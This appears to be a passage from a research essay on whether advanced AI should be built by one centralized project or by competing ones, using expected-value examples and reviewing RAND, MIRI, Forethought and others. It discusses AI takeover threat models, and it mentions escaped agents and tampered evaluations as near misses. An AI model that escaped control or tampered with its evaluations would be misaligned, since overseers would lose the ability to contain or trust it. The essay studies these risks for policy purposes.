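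n − 1 = 4 × 2.8² / 0.84² ≈ 44

That means about 45 projects of each kind. With eight of each, the test would detect the difference only about one time in six.

The test needs more projects when extreme results are more common. Kurtosis measures the weight of extreme values and is 3 for a normal distribution. The required sample grows roughly in proportion to kurtosis minus one, so the test needs about 110 projects of each kind at a kurtosis of 6 and about 180 at 9. The outcomes of technology projects probably have heavy tails, since a few huge successes and failures dominate their history.

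Even perfect data on growth could not give the chance of extinction, because no country in the data died out. Any estimate extrapolated beyond the worst recorded decade would depend almost entirely on the choice of curve. For example, Knutsen's autocracies have mean growth of 1.0 per cent and a standard deviation of 3.2 points. With those figures, a normal distribution gives odds of about 1 in 10³² that an economy loses 99 per cent of its output per person in ten years, which means shrinking by about 37 per cent a year. A Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, gives about 1 in 90,000 for the same mean and standard deviation. Both are odds of economic collapse rather than extinction, since GDP per person has no meaning for a country without people.

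### When more variance is worth accepting

If a single project did widen the range of outcomes, whether that was bad would depend on what people could do after a failure. Suppose an established policy yields 5 a year, while a new one is equally likely to yield 8 or 0 a year, and everyone can see which after one year. Over ten years, a country that can return to the old policy expects to get 62.5 from trying the new one, because it gets 80 if the new policy works and 45 if it fails. That is more than the 50 it would get by keeping the old policy. If it cannot return, trying the new policy yields 80 or nothing, for an average of 40, and keeping the old one is better.

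Countries can usually recover from a large loss of income, though slowly. An economy that loses 30 per cent of its income needs 43 per cent growth to regain it, and several have managed this. Extinction and, by definition, permanent dictatorship are irreversible, so an AGI project that ended in either would resemble the version of the example in which recovery is impossible.

The decision also depends on how much better the best outcome is than a good one. Suppose an irreversible catastrophe has a value of 0, a safe but flawed future 80, and the best attainable future 100. Suppose also that competing projects would certainly reach 80, while a single project would cause a catastrophe with probability p and otherwise reach 100. The single project is then worth choosing as long as p is below 20 per cent.

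Many people would value the step from 80 to 100 less than an equal step lower down, because a free, safe and prosperous world already has most of what they care about. This makes their value function concave. If value is the square root of the score, the safe future is worth 8.94 and the best one 10, so the acceptable risk falls to 10.6 per cent. If value is instead proportional to the score and the best future scores 1,000, the acceptable risk is 92 per cent. Disagreement about how good the future could be can therefore matter more than disagreement about growth statistics.

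Arriving sooner also has limited value. If a good future lasted 1,000 equally valuable years, gaining one more year at the start would justify at most an extra 0.1 percentage points of catastrophe risk. Someone who counts only people alive today would accept more risk, since many of them will die while waiting. But less than 1 per cent of the world's population dies each year, so even if AGI prevented every death, saving lives would justify less than one extra percentage point of extinction risk for each year gained. The larger argument for speed is the strategic one of arriving before a more dangerous rival.

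### If the default is already a disaster

MIRI rejects the assumption made so far that the alternative to a single project is fairly safe. *The Problem* (2024) reports that MIRI's research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. If they are right, gambling on a single project may be the best choice available.

When the only possible outcomes are catastrophe and success, variance is a misleading guide to which option is better, because it is highest when the two are equally likely. Lowering the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 50 per cent increases the variance, and so does raising the risk from 10 to 30 per cent, but almost everyone would want the first change and almost nobody would want the second.

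A better version of the argument concerns uncertainty about an untried arrangement. Suppose that nobody knows whether a single project would multiply the odds of catastrophe by four or divide them by four, and both seem equally likely:

| Risk on the default path | If the project helps | If it harms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7% | 30.8% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 20.0% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| 75% | 42.9% | 92.3% | 67.6% |

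The same uncertainty raises the risk when the default is fairly safe and lowers it when the default is very dangerous. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, which can rise further than it can fall, so they should expect to lose from such a gamble. Gan starts from a scenario in which the risk is 75 per cent, and someone who accepts that figure should expect to gain, because it can fall further than it can rise.

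However, the gamble also has to be better than the other ways of escaping a dangerous default, and the people who fear that default most tend to prefer the alternatives. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that an American national project could fail in numerous ways, many of them catastrophic, and would probably alarm other countries. Its best argument for such a project is that it might make stopping easier, because a halt would need the cooperation of fewer developers. If its work came to seem too dangerous, the project could also switch to designing the technology to enforce a halt.

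*AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, proposes an even less centralized approach. The same forecasters had earlier predicted that the race would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. They now propose delaying superintelligence until 2040, publishing all AI research and letting dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, while countries deter each other by being able to destroy each other's computing capacity. If that plan is feasible, it offers more time than a crash project and puts less power in one place. A single fast project looks better only to someone who thinks both that the default is terrible and no slower plan can work.

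Others dispute that the default is so terrible. *Success without dignity*, an essay that sketches how humanity might avoid an AI takeover, argues for a "nontrivial" chance of success even if the communities working on the problem hardly grow. Even if that is right, the risk could still be high enough to make the bottom row of the table relevant.

### RAND's advice to keep options open

In September 2026, the research organisation RAND advised the United States not to commit itself yet. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes the recommended "Freedom of Action" strategy as spending money now so that the country can still choose among very different policies later.

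RAND compares seven strategies. Under "dominance" the United States leads AI development and suppresses everyone else's. Under a moratorium it seeks a verified worldwide halt, and as a last resort it builds hardened, self-sufficient settlements where some people might survive. Under "co-development", which comes closest to a single project for the world, an American-led consortium that includes China pools computing power and shares control. As Clark describes them, none of the strategies depends on how many American laboratories there should be.

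The choice between them depends on five unknowns: how near the danger is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can agree on restraint, whether one country can gain a decisive lead, and whether controls on technology can stop rival programmes. RAND thinks that acting alone may be sensible if a decisive lead is possible. But as Katzke and Futerman describe, a single project would gain that lead over fellow citizens as well as over China. If controls cannot stop rival programmes, a project that paused at the dangerous stage might lose its lead.

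Waiting for more evidence before merging competing companies into a single project could reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that the competing companies carry a 20 per cent risk and that a single project is equally likely to carry 10 or 30 per cent. Merging now and never merging both give an average risk of 20 per cent. Waiting to find out which figure is right, and merging only if it is 10, lowers the average to 15 per cent, or to 18 per cent if the evidence points the right way only seven times in ten. Waiting is therefore better if the delay adds less than five points of risk in the first case, or two in the second, and if the government can still merge the companies afterwards. RAND's proposed tools for monitoring frontier systems, verifying agreements and responding to emergencies would help whether or not the companies merge.

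Clark stresses that keeping options open is expensive. He thinks current American policy mostly matches the strategy that RAND calls "acceleration", which relies on markets and rapid iteration to produce safety, and he compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes. Keeping options open also works badly if danger is close, because some options expire. By the time a government has clear evidence, one company may already be too far ahead to control.

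An earlier RAND paper gives a different reason not to rush. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the expectation of an overwhelming prize for the first country to build AGI is itself dangerous. It draws on the Cold War, when the nuclear rivalry became more stable as each side gained forces that could survive a first strike, leaving both with less reason to strike first. For AI, it recommends making the whole American AI ecosystem more resilient. Putting every leading researcher and most of the chips in one secure project would make that harder, unless the project spread out its sites and kept copies of its work.

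Cibralic (2026), in *The Strategist's Dilemma*, also for RAND, rejects the idea that leaders should simply weigh all risks and benefits together. Leaders owe special protection to their own citizens, but everyone has reason to prevent grave harm to anyone. Cibralic argues that catastrophic and irreversible risk should therefore limit which strategies are permissible, and that leaders should consider national advantage only when choosing among those that remain. On this view, a government could accept more ordinary variance in outcomes to move faster, but not a substantial risk of extinction. The rule gives less guidance if every available strategy exceeds the limit, and MIRI would presumably say that most do. Choosing the least dangerous strategy then seems natural, but that again requires comparing risks that nobody can measure well.

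An international project could also preserve options by having an expiry date. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* proposes making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary, partly to stop early decisions from becoming permanent. An expiry date would do little if the project became powerful enough to ignore it, so the members would need to keep some power outside the project, for example through the kill switches and divided encryption keys in Forethought's treaty.

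### Evidence worth collecting

If waiting is worthwhile only when it brings information, governments should know what information they want, and matched research programmes would be the most direct source. The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission had 297 research projects in its first year. The department could choose 90 problems, assign each at random either to one merged team or to several rival teams with the same total budget, and decide how to score the results before anyone starts. That would meet the requirement of 45 programmes of each kind. Heavier tails might call for 220, which would still fit within an effort of that size. The results would show how much speed centralization gains in ordinary research and whether it widens the spread of outcomes. They would not show how likely a catastrophe is, because none of these programmes could cause one.

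Near misses are more useful for that because they happen far more often than catastrophes. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for intensive care units in India, defines a near miss as an unplanned event that could have caused harm but did not. The guidelines also describe how easily people misuse such records. The safety researcher Herbert Heinrich estimated that workplaces have 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries for every major injury. People came to call this ratio a law, although nobody tested it for more than thirty years. Nobody has tested such a ratio for AI, so we cannot calculate a probability of extinction from a count of escaped agents or tampered evaluations.

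Comparing near misses could show which arrangement is more accident-prone. If one arrangement had twice as many near misses per test as the other, about 25 incidents in one and 50 in the other would usually be enough to detect the difference. Both would have to define near misses the same way and look for them equally hard, because otherwise the more careful one would appear more dangerous. A secret project would also have to let an outsider see its records.

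Forecasters can compare a single project with several before either arrangement exists. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates that the risk of an AI takeover ranges from 7 per cent under the most ambitious plan to 75 per cent under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort on safety. The plans differ in how much effort and institutional support go into safety, so the gap does not measure the effect of having one project or several. It does suggest that effort and support could matter a great deal under either arrangement.

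Asking forecasters directly about the number of projects creates another problem, because a government is most likely to merge the companies when something has already gone wrong. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance of an AI emergency, and the government merges the companies in 60 per cent of emergencies and 5 per cent of other cases. The risk of catastrophe is 40 per cent in an emergency and 10 per cent otherwise, whether or not the companies are merged. An accurate forecaster would put the risk of catastrophe at 34 per cent if a merger happens and 14 per cent if it does not, even though merging has no effect on the risk.

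Forecasters could avoid this by imagining that a coin toss on a fixed date decides whether the companies merge, but nobody could score their answers because the toss will not happen. Readers could at least learn whose judgement to trust from answers to shorter-term questions, such as whether a partial merger would be followed within a year by fewer thefts of model weights, a delayed training run or a Chinese merger in response.
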